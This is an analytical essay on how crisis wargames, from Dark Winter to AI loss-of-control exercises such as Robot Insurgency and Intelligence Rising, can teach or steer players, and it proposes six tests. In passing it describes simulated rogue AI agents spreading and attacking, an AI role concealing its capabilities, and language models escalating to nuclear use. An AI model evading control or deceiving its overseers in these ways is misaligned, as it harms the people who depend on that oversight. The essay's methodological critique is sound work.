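The shortage depends much more on the 3,000 initial infections than on the transmission rate. Meltzer and colleagues assumed 100 initial infections. Even if each of those people infected ten others, there would be 1,100 cases after one round, and 2.4 million doses would be enough. Leitenberg's point about the rate therefore matters less than his broader complaint that there was no justification for crediting real terrorist groups with biological skills they didn't have. Without those skills, a group could not infect 3,000 people in three shopping malls.

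Leitenberg could check the smallpox transmission rate against doctors' records of decades of outbreaks. Nobody has a comparable record for runaway AI agents, so a critic of RAND's Robot Insurgency can't yet show that its agents spread three times too far.

### From the exercise to the vaccination campaign

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney watched tapes of Dark Winter and asked for a briefing, Pitt Med reports. Somebody then posted letters containing anthrax to two senators and several news organisations, killing five people and infecting 17 others.

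The anthrax letters proved that a biological attack on the United States was possible, but they supported little else in the scenario. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so there was no second round of patients. The exercise's briefings had strongly implied that Iraq was responsible for the simulated attack, whereas the FBI eventually blamed the letters on a scientist at an American army laboratory, who died before any trial.

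In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate half a million military personnel and then about as many health workers against smallpox. Nunn had told Congress after the exercise that emergency workers would need vaccination well before an attack. Relias Media's *Is fear of airborne smallpox behind the federal government's desire for more health care immunizations?* reports that the government's vaccine advisers had first anticipated about 15,000 vaccinations and had received no specific assessment of the threat.

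Dark Winter's influence on the plan is uncertain. Barrett writes that the briefings brought support for the campaign, but cites only SourceWatch, a website that tracks lobbying. Scientific American reported that the plan was partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and called Dark Winter the gravest of them. But the government was also reacting to the anthrax letters and preparing for a war with Iraq, and could have adopted the same plan without the exercise.

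When the campaign ended in 2003, only 38,257 civilian health workers had received the vaccine, less than 8% of the target. Several hospitals refused to take part because the live virus in the vaccine could infect vulnerable patients, and the CDC reported more than 50 heart complications. If Dark Winter did help to bring about the campaign, its exaggerations contributed to harming people. Enlarging the vaccine stockpile was a better response to the same fear, since stored vaccine harmed nobody.

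The Hopkins centre later studied how experts warn the public about catastrophic risks (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022). Biodefence specialists told its researchers that exercises like Dark Winter had been particularly influential. But one thought the anthrax letters had done more to raise awareness than his own efforts. Another had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff until 12 September 2001, when members of Congress started contacting him.

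The specialists also said that people who describe a danger without offering a remedy invite accusations of fearmongering. One called his own method "hurt 'em and heal 'em". Offering a remedy is a sensible way to keep an audience, and it makes a warning more useful but not more accurate. An organiser with something to recommend also has an extra reason to make the danger look large.

The same study describes how extreme assumptions damaged another warning. In 1983, scientists publicised the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would cool the whole planet. To impress decision-makers, one team assumed a 10,000-megaton war. Other scientists called the focus on the worst case manipulative. Some of those critics still expected serious climate effects, but the argument over the numbers probably made the public doubt the whole theory.

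### Cyber ShockWave

In February 2010, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, had former officials respond to a simulated cyberattack in front of CNN's cameras. In the scenario, malicious software hidden in a smartphone app for basketball fans disabled the mobile phone network, and then much of the eastern United States lost electricity. CNN broadcast an edited version of the exercise a few days later.

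Sceptics saw the exercise as an advertisement. Its backers included General Dynamics, a defence contractor, and SMobile Systems, which sold security software for phones. Michael Chertoff, who played the national security adviser, had recently founded a security consultancy. The organisers replied that the government wasn't ready for a large cyberattack and that the public should see how its leaders might respond.

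Opening the exercise with a phone app suited SMobile well, whoever suggested it. But the players' most useful discovery was that they weren't sure the president had the legal authority to order infected phones off private networks. A lawyer could investigate that question without trusting any of the sponsors.

Later attacks confirmed that hackers could disrupt essential services. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours by breaking into power companies' control systems, not by infecting the public's phones. In 2021, criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the line as a precaution, and petrol stations across the American south-east ran dry. But neither attack involved the chain of failures in Cyber ShockWave, where each breakdown set off a bigger one.

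### Event 201

In October 2019, the Hopkins centre, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held Event 201, a pandemic exercise in New York. The players, mostly from business, government and public health, faced a new coronavirus that had passed from pigs to people. Within three months, a real coronavirus was spreading from Wuhan, China.

People online took the resemblance as proof that the organisers had planned the pandemic, or at least known about it. The centre replied in January 2020 that it had not made a prediction and that its fictional virus differed from the real one. The exercise was also broadcast on the internet, which is hard to explain if it was a rehearsal for a plot. A coronavirus was an unsurprising choice because two others had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002. The timing was unsurprising too, because organisations run pandemic exercises so often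 that almost any pandemic will closely follow one.

Some people then made the opposite mistake of praising the exercise as a prophecy. In the scenario, reproduced in RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario*, 65 million people die in 18 months. The World Health Organization later estimated that the real pandemic caused about 15 million deaths over two years. The designers also ruled out a vaccine in the first year, but Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, less than a year after China reported the first cases.

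The death toll wasn't absurd as a planning assumption. By a common estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 50 million people when the world's population was much smaller. COVID-19 showed that the organisers were right to rehearse a pandemic, but their assumption about vaccines was wrong, and a government that had planned around it would have been slow to order vaccines.

A lower transmission rate would have answered much of the criticism of Dark Winter, and different sponsors might have made Cyber ShockWave easier to trust. But no change to the design of Event 201 would have satisfied people who treat the rehearsal of a disaster as evidence of a plan to cause it. Comparing the exercise to a fire drill does not persuade them either, for the same reason.

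The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also seems to have become more careful about its older work. Its page for *Dark Winter* now opens with a notice that the scenario and the inputs used to model its impact were fictional. The notice should help readers who mistake the exercise for a real plot, but it is less useful to anyone asking whether the transmission rate was reasonable, because the designers had defended that rate as an estimate from real outbreaks.

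### The Transition Integrity Project

In June 2020, the Transition Integrity Project had more than 100 people act out four versions of that year's American presidential election and its aftermath. Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown University, and the historian Nils Gilman had set up the project because they feared that President Donald Trump might not accept defeat. The players included Democrats and Republicans, but most of the Republicans opposed Trump. Every game except the one in which Joe Biden won clearly came close to disaster, with street violence and a constitutional deadlock.

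Trump's supporters called the project a plan for a coup. They had evidence from one game, in which Biden won the popular vote but lost the election, and John Podesta, the Democratic strategist playing him, refused to concede. Podesta's team asked the governors of two states to send electors for Biden anyway. The organisers replied that the players had been acting, and that the exercise was meant to find weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

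Podesta's move was part of a game, not a plan, and it is a fair example of what Schelling valued, since few Democrats would have proposed it in their own name. The critics had a better argument about the rest of the project. People who distrusted Trump played his side, so his team's conduct in the game partly reflected what his opponents expected. The project's report also advised Trump's opponents, among other things, to prepare for protests as well as lawsuits. Readers could reasonably call that partisan, although the organisers published it under their own names.

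After losing in November, Trump refused to concede. His allies assembled unofficial slates of electors in seven states, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol. The people who had called the premise hysterical were wrong. Still, the games were a poor guide to how the crisis would end. The report had warned against relying on the courts, but judges rejected nearly all of the lawsuits, state officials of both parties certified the results, and Biden took office on schedule. The exercise had also identified rival electors as a weak point in the system, but it had not shown that Trump's side, rather than Biden's, would try to use them.

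### Accurate warnings that changed little

The complaint about several pandemic exercises is that they were accurate and nobody acted on them. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which tourists returning from China carried a new influenza virus that killed 586,000 Americans. Its report described states struggling to get federal supplies because there was no standard way to request them. COVID-19 reached the country a few months later, and its American death toll passed the fictional one in 2021.

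The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* describes a test of the country's readiness for an influenza pandemic close to the worst case it had planned for. The report concluded that Britain could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Many of the gaps it identified were still there in 2020. The exercise was set in the seventh week of the response and concentrated on treating patients and managing the surge, so even acting on every recommendation would have given officials little practice in stopping a disease while there were still only a few cases.

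In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist, calls the pandemic games an "ironic historical footnote". He doesn't blame their designers. He thinks organisers too often invite people who already agree with one another, or who have no power to act on what they learn, and then relax when they should be taking the findings to officials. He wants organisers to tell compelling stories instead of producing bland lists of insights, and notes that a novel about bioterrorism helped to interest President Bill Clinton in the subject.

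This remedy brings organisers closer to the behaviour that gets them accused of alarmism. Dougherty warns against overselling, but also says designers should sometimes "push the envelope" when a finding is critical. Dark Winter had a famous cast, simulated television news and a frightening video, and it reached the vice president, whereas Crimson Contagion produced a 70-page report. An ambitious organiser could easily conclude that frightening people works, even though the comparison can't show how much the drama helped, because terrorist attacks also made Dark Winter topical within three months.

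Another smallpox game suggests that organisers can keep an audience's attention without an extreme transmission rate. In January 2005 the centre behind Dark Winter, by then at the University of Pittsburgh, helped to run Atlantic Storm, in which former secretary of state Madeleine Albright played the American president. According to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*, the organisers cut the rate from ten to three, and one of them said that the problem was big enough "with conservative estimates". Nearly 90,000 people still died in the scenario. The players learned that the United States had enough vaccine for its whole population while Italy had enough for about a tenth, and they argued over whether Americans would agree to share.

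The lower rate had answered one of Leitenberg's objections, but he still thought no terrorist group could carry out the attack that began the game. He accused the designers of "grossly misleading assumptions" about how easily terrorists could make and spread smallpox as a dry powder, which he said neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had ever managed.

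## How to tell teaching from steering

Leitenberg could criticise the premise of Atlantic Storm by pointing to what real weapons programmes had failed to do. An observer of a loss-of-control exercise has fewer such facts and has to judge the exercise mostly by how its organisers designed, ran and reported it. Professional wargamers have worked on this problem for years, because armed forces make expensive decisions based on games about wars that haven't happened.

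### What professionals mean by a good game

In October 2017, Stephen Downes-Martin chaired a group of experienced wargamers who tried to define validity and utility. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, call a game valid if the sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design, the organisers run it as designed, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts it as valid. A game has utility if its participants gain something and people act on it in a way that visibly affects national security, though utility can also be negative.

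The group called these definitions necessary but insufficient. The sponsor's acceptance is the weakest part, because a sponsor who wanted a particular conclusion will accept a game that delivers it.

Half of the group studied "malign" games, which look valid but lead decision-makers into poor decisions. They concluded that, at best, the deception comes from well-meaning people who think they are right and that "anything that might contradict them must be avoided". In loss-of-control exercises, this is a more likely risk than corruption, since most of the organisers plainly believe in the danger.

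However, the professional standards don't rule out all steering. The other half of the group listed the characteristics of good games, which include dealing with "unintended negative lessons" so that players don't take them away. That makes sense when a navy is training its officers, but if the lesson is disputed, an organiser who follows this advice may correct players who have drawn a reasonable conclusion.

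Elizabeth Bartels, then an analyst at RAND, gave sponsors stricter advice in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016). She told them to "learn from wargames, rather than prove with wargames", and to use another method if they wanted a number. By that advice, a wargame is the wrong way to estimate the probability that AI will escape human control.

An observer can turn this advice, together with the problems in earlier exercises, into six questions.

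### Could play have ended otherwise, and has it?

Downes-Martin and colleagues say that organisers shouldn't call an event a wargame unless Blue, the players' own side, can lose. Bartels likewise considers an occasional Blue defeat a sign of a fair game. They worried about military games in which the general's plan always works. Critics of loss-of-control exercises suspect that Blue always loses, so they should ask whether Blue can win. An AI company's exercise in which its safety plan always succeeded would still fail the original test of whether Blue can lose.

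Before a session, an observer can ask the organisers what players could do to bring about a different ending. Afterwards, the observer needs a record of several runs. If each run independently has probability *p* of a good ending, the chance of no good endings in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even if *p* were 53%, four runs would all end badly about 5% of the time, so four bad endings are weak evidence that the outcome is fixed. After 43 runs with only bad endings, a *p* above about 7% would be hard to believe.

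If two groups start in the same position, make different decisions and reach different endings for reasons the facilitator can explain, that is better evidence of teaching than varied endings alone. Varied endings aren't enough if dice produced all the variation.

Branching stories take longer to write, and the more a facilitator improvises, the harder it is to compare runs. RAND's format is short enough, at two hours, for busy officials to attend, partly because the organisers prepare only one version of the second turn. Using a single version is a reasonable compromise if the organisers then report what the players wanted and don't treat the bad turn of events as a finding.

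### Do findings change when a disputed assumption changes?

The best way to tell whether an exercise is teaching or steering is to run it with and without the disputed premise. In Robot Insurgency, half the groups could learn in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, and the other half that a criminal gang did, with the same damage and number of infected systems. If both halves asked for quicker attribution, that recommendation wouldn't depend on believing in rogue AI. If only the first half wanted a back channel to Beijing, the report should label that advice as conditional on the premise.

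A few extra runs are enough to detect a very large effect. Suppose all four groups facing rogue agents asked for the back channel and none of four other groups did. There are 70 ways to pick four groups out of eight, and only two of them give a split that lopsided, so chance alone would produce it about 3% of the time.

Smaller effects need many more groups. If a share *p₁* of groups make a recommendation with the premise and *p₂* make it without, the number of groups needed for each version is roughly:

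*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For shares of 80% and 40%, the formula gives about 20 groups per version. Forty two-hour sessions with 12 players each would take 960 player-hours, about two-thirds of the total Girven gave for a year of RAND's games. RAND could run such an experiment, but it would use most of a year's playing time on one question.

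In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a wargame experiment with more than 100 national security experts and compared their behaviour with that of language models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed.

Organisers may want to let language models play all the roles, because a model can repeat a scenario hundreds of times. In earlier research, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises between them. In a newer trial, described in War on the Rocks, the models took peaceful ways out until the experimenters changed the game, then used nuclear weapons. The experimenters suspect that a game's objectives cause the escalation, rather than the models' dispositions, but they had only three cases with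 a few runs each. Victory conditions may similarly explain why no team in Intelligence Rising delayed its most advanced AI.

But another War on the Rocks essay calls it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by models as wargaming, because wargames study how people think. A model's reaction to a new premise is a poor guide to how a deputy secretary would react. Models would be more useful for finding out which premises matter, so that organisers can test those in the few games they can run with people.

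*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the safety of using language models in open-ended wargames. Anyone who wants to base policy advice on such games should first write a *safety case*, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the method is sound enough for that use. Outsiders can audit the safety case only if the organisers keep the prompts, the model versions and the transcripts of every run, including uneventful ones.

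### Did sceptics help design, run or play it?

Downes-Martin and colleagues want an independent review board that can examine everything from a game's assumptions to its adjudication and analysis. They also say sponsors should play on the opposing side, never on Blue or as adjudicators. In a loss-of-control exercise, the opposing side is usually the AI, so a donor who is afraid of AI could take that role while someone else decides whether the AI's plans work.

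Sceptics have the most influence as designers or adjudicators. A sceptical player has much less, because even someone who doubts that AI could escape will spend the session advising a president in a scenario where it already has.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that Intelligence Rising's existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks, which limits diversity.

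The AI Futures Project's exercise seems more open to outsiders. After one run, a reader objected online that the game probably included too few AIs with separate goals, and expected thousands or millions in reality. Someone familiar with the run replied that the five largest groups of AIs had controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, and invited the reader to play and to write a variant scenario. Running that scenario would show whether the number of AIs with separate goals affects who wins.

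On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo also discussed feedback on *AI 2040* from other policy specialists. The discussion helps people judge the plan, but a critic who responds after publication has no say in a facilitator's rulings.

Involving sceptics can mean weeks of argument about the scenario, and some will refuse to have their names attached to it. Organisers can also pick a mild sceptic who objects to nothing important, and even a strong sceptic will have biases. A quicker alternative is for a believer and a sceptic to each write down, before the exercise, how they would rule on ten likely moves. If they agreed on eight, readers would know to treat rulings on the other two with caution.

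Organizers can recruit participants across a political divide. The election exercises described in *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* included veterans of the first Trump administration.

### Are the premise, rules, funders and all runs published?

Bartels complains that wargame reports too often give the main findings without explaining the design. She thinks documentation matters most when the designers have an interest in the result, as contractors who want more work do, because it lets other people check their reasoning.

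Leaving runs out of a report can matter as much as leaving out the rules. If an organiser ran 50 games and reported only the five that ended in spectacular disaster, the report could be accurate in every detail and still give readers a false impression. There is no sign that RAND chose its four Robot Insurgency runs this way, but outsiders could compare the published reports only with Girven's total, not with a list of runs. Organisers could keep a public register, with about as much work as a spreadsheet takes, listing each session's date, scenario version and number of players beforehand and its ending afterwards.

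Publishing the full script has a bigger drawback, since future players might read it and learn who the attacker is. RAND could show each script to an outside reviewer while the scenario is in use, then publish it when the scenario is retired.

Officials also need privacy to speak freely. One player who wrote about two runs of the AI Futures exercise withheld their own role and the other players' names, citing the Chatham House Rule. Under that rule, people may repeat what they heard but not identify who said it, so organisers can still publish the dice odds and the endings.

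Other organisers already publish a good deal of material. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), for Australian exercises about how businesses use AI, comes with printable briefings, discussion prompts and reporting templates. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) announced an aim to build an open archive of wargames. The AI Futures Project lets people apply to run its exercise themselves, and the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance put the opening premise and roles in a public event listing.

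### Does the debrief separate decisions from premises?

At the end of a session, a facilitator can put three lists on the wall: what the organisers told the players, what the players decided, and what the facilitator ruled. In Robot Insurgency, "the agents spread worldwide" belongs on the first list and "we would call Beijing" belongs on the second.

Smith and colleagues distinguish teaching from steering fairly well in writing. For example, they attribute players' pessimism about fighting the agents to the extent of the spread "that the scenario presented". Such qualifications are easy to lose in a retelling like Axios' account of Intelligence Rising.

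Without a debrief, players can badly misread what happened. In one run of the AI Futures exercise, the Western AI's goals matched those of humans, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western powers tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was holding back. Its horrified allies assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI said it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI. Without that explanation, the other players could have gone home thinking they had seen how a treacherous AI behaves.

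Organisers need to make the same distinction in their own thinking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that years of running Intelligence Rising made them more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected Western states' autonomy. One reason is that players usually portrayed China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States. But 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain and only one in Asia, so the designers may have changed their minds partly because of what players in Britain imagined.

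A proper debrief might take 20 minutes of a two-hour session, and the most senior player may have to leave before it starts. Players could instead write their main decision on a card before each new briefing. This would also stop them from falsely remembering, after learning that an AI was responsible, that they had suspected it all along.

### Do players reason better, or only worry more?

An exercise can make players more worried and still teach them something, so organisers need to measure both. Before and after the game, they could ask players how likely the scenario is and which policies they support. They could also have players rate a mix of strong and weak short arguments about AI, some alarming and some reassuring.

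Suppose that before the game, players rate the strong alarming arguments 6 out of 10 on average and the weak ones 5. If the averages afterwards are 8 and 7, the players have become more receptive to alarm but no better at judging the arguments. If the averages are 7 and 3, they have learned to tell strong arguments from weak ones. The reassuring arguments test whether players have learned to dismiss anyone who tells them not to worry.

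The before-and-after scores need a comparison group, because a real AI incident in the same week could change everyone's answers. If 24 officials accept an invitation, the organisers could draw lots to choose 12 to play this month and 12 to play next month. Both groups would answer the questions at the same times, before the second group played, so the second group's answers would show how opinions changed without the game. Giving that group the expert's briefing to read would also show whether playing adds anything beyond reading a memo. One pair of groups would provide little evidence, so the organisers would need to repeat this over many sessions.

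Asking busy officials to fill in two questionnaires will annoy some of them. Deciding which arguments are strong is harder. Believers and sceptics would have to agree on this beforehand, which would be easiest for arguments that contain a definite mistake, such as treating a detailed story as more likely than a vague one. The questionnaire would then measure only a narrow kind of good judgement, but organisers would still learn more from it than from players' comments as they leave.

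### Three exercises compared

In this table, "not published" means that the organisers' main public accounts don't answer the question. It doesn't mean that the answer is no.

| Question | Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other endings? | Players' advice varies; culprit and spread fixed | Yes, through decisions, dice and rulings | Yes, humans and AIs have both won |
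| Disputed premise changed? | Changed runs planned; results not published | Not published | Yes, but other conditions changed too |
| Sceptics involved? | Not published | Not published; facilitators come from designers' networks | Not published; one online critic invited to play |
| Open records? | Premise, donors and a summary of four runs; full script not published | Many rules and client types; record forms completed for 17 of 43 games | Opening premise; full set of runs not published |
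| Decisions separated from premises? | Mostly, in the written report | Partly; debriefs covered the fast pace | Some hidden goals explained afterwards; standard debrief not published |
| Effect on players' reasoning? | Not published | Evaluations done, for separate publication | Not published; individual players' accounts only |

The gaps limit what each organiser can claim, but they don't show that anyone steered the players. RAND can say what 50 people asked for in a crisis it described, but can't yet say which of those requests people would still make if the culprit were different. The AI Futures Project can fairly deny that its exercise always ends in doom, but it would need a full list of runs to show how often it does. Without published evaluations, neither organisers nor critics can show whether players left with better or worse judgement.

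RAND is closest to filling one of the gaps. It has suggested variations of the exercise, including some in which players would criticise a finished response plan, but these would test possible remedies rather than the premise. To test the premise, RAND would have to change who carried out the attack.

### Every teacher selects

Someone who runs these exercises could object that all teaching is selective, and that "steering" might just be a critic's word for a lesson the critic dislikes. A history teacher with one lesson on the causes of war has to leave out most wars, and nobody calls that manipulation. Two hours is barely enough for one crisis, and organisers who had to give equal time to every doubt about AI would teach nothing.

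The objection is right about selection, and an exercise about runaway AI doesn't have to include a pandemic for balance. But the history teacher's pupils can look up the wars the lesson left out, and they can disagree with the teacher about the causes and still get a good mark. Players have the same freedom only if they know which facts the organisers invented and can doubt those facts without doing badly in the game.

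It also matters whether the organisers are selecting from facts or assumptions. They can teach as fact that AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company in July 2026. The claim that a single unsafe system would ruin everything is an assumption, and a fair teacher would say so or let some groups play without it. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, wrote five scenarios for advanced AI, ranging from a plateau in its abilities to a rapid takeoff. They too had to leave things out, but readers can compare the scenarios and see how the assumptions change the outcome. A facilitator with time for only one scenario could describe the other four in a minute.

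The objection is stronger against an observer who demands all six practices from everyone. A student group can't run 40 sessions, and a standard that only RAND could meet would leave RAND as the only organiser. The practices expected of an organiser should depend on what it claims. An evening meant to get students thinking needs only an honest introduction and a debrief. An organiser that tells Congress its games support spending $50 billion on off switches should first have run the exercise without the rogue AI, and should be able to name the sceptic who adjudicated.
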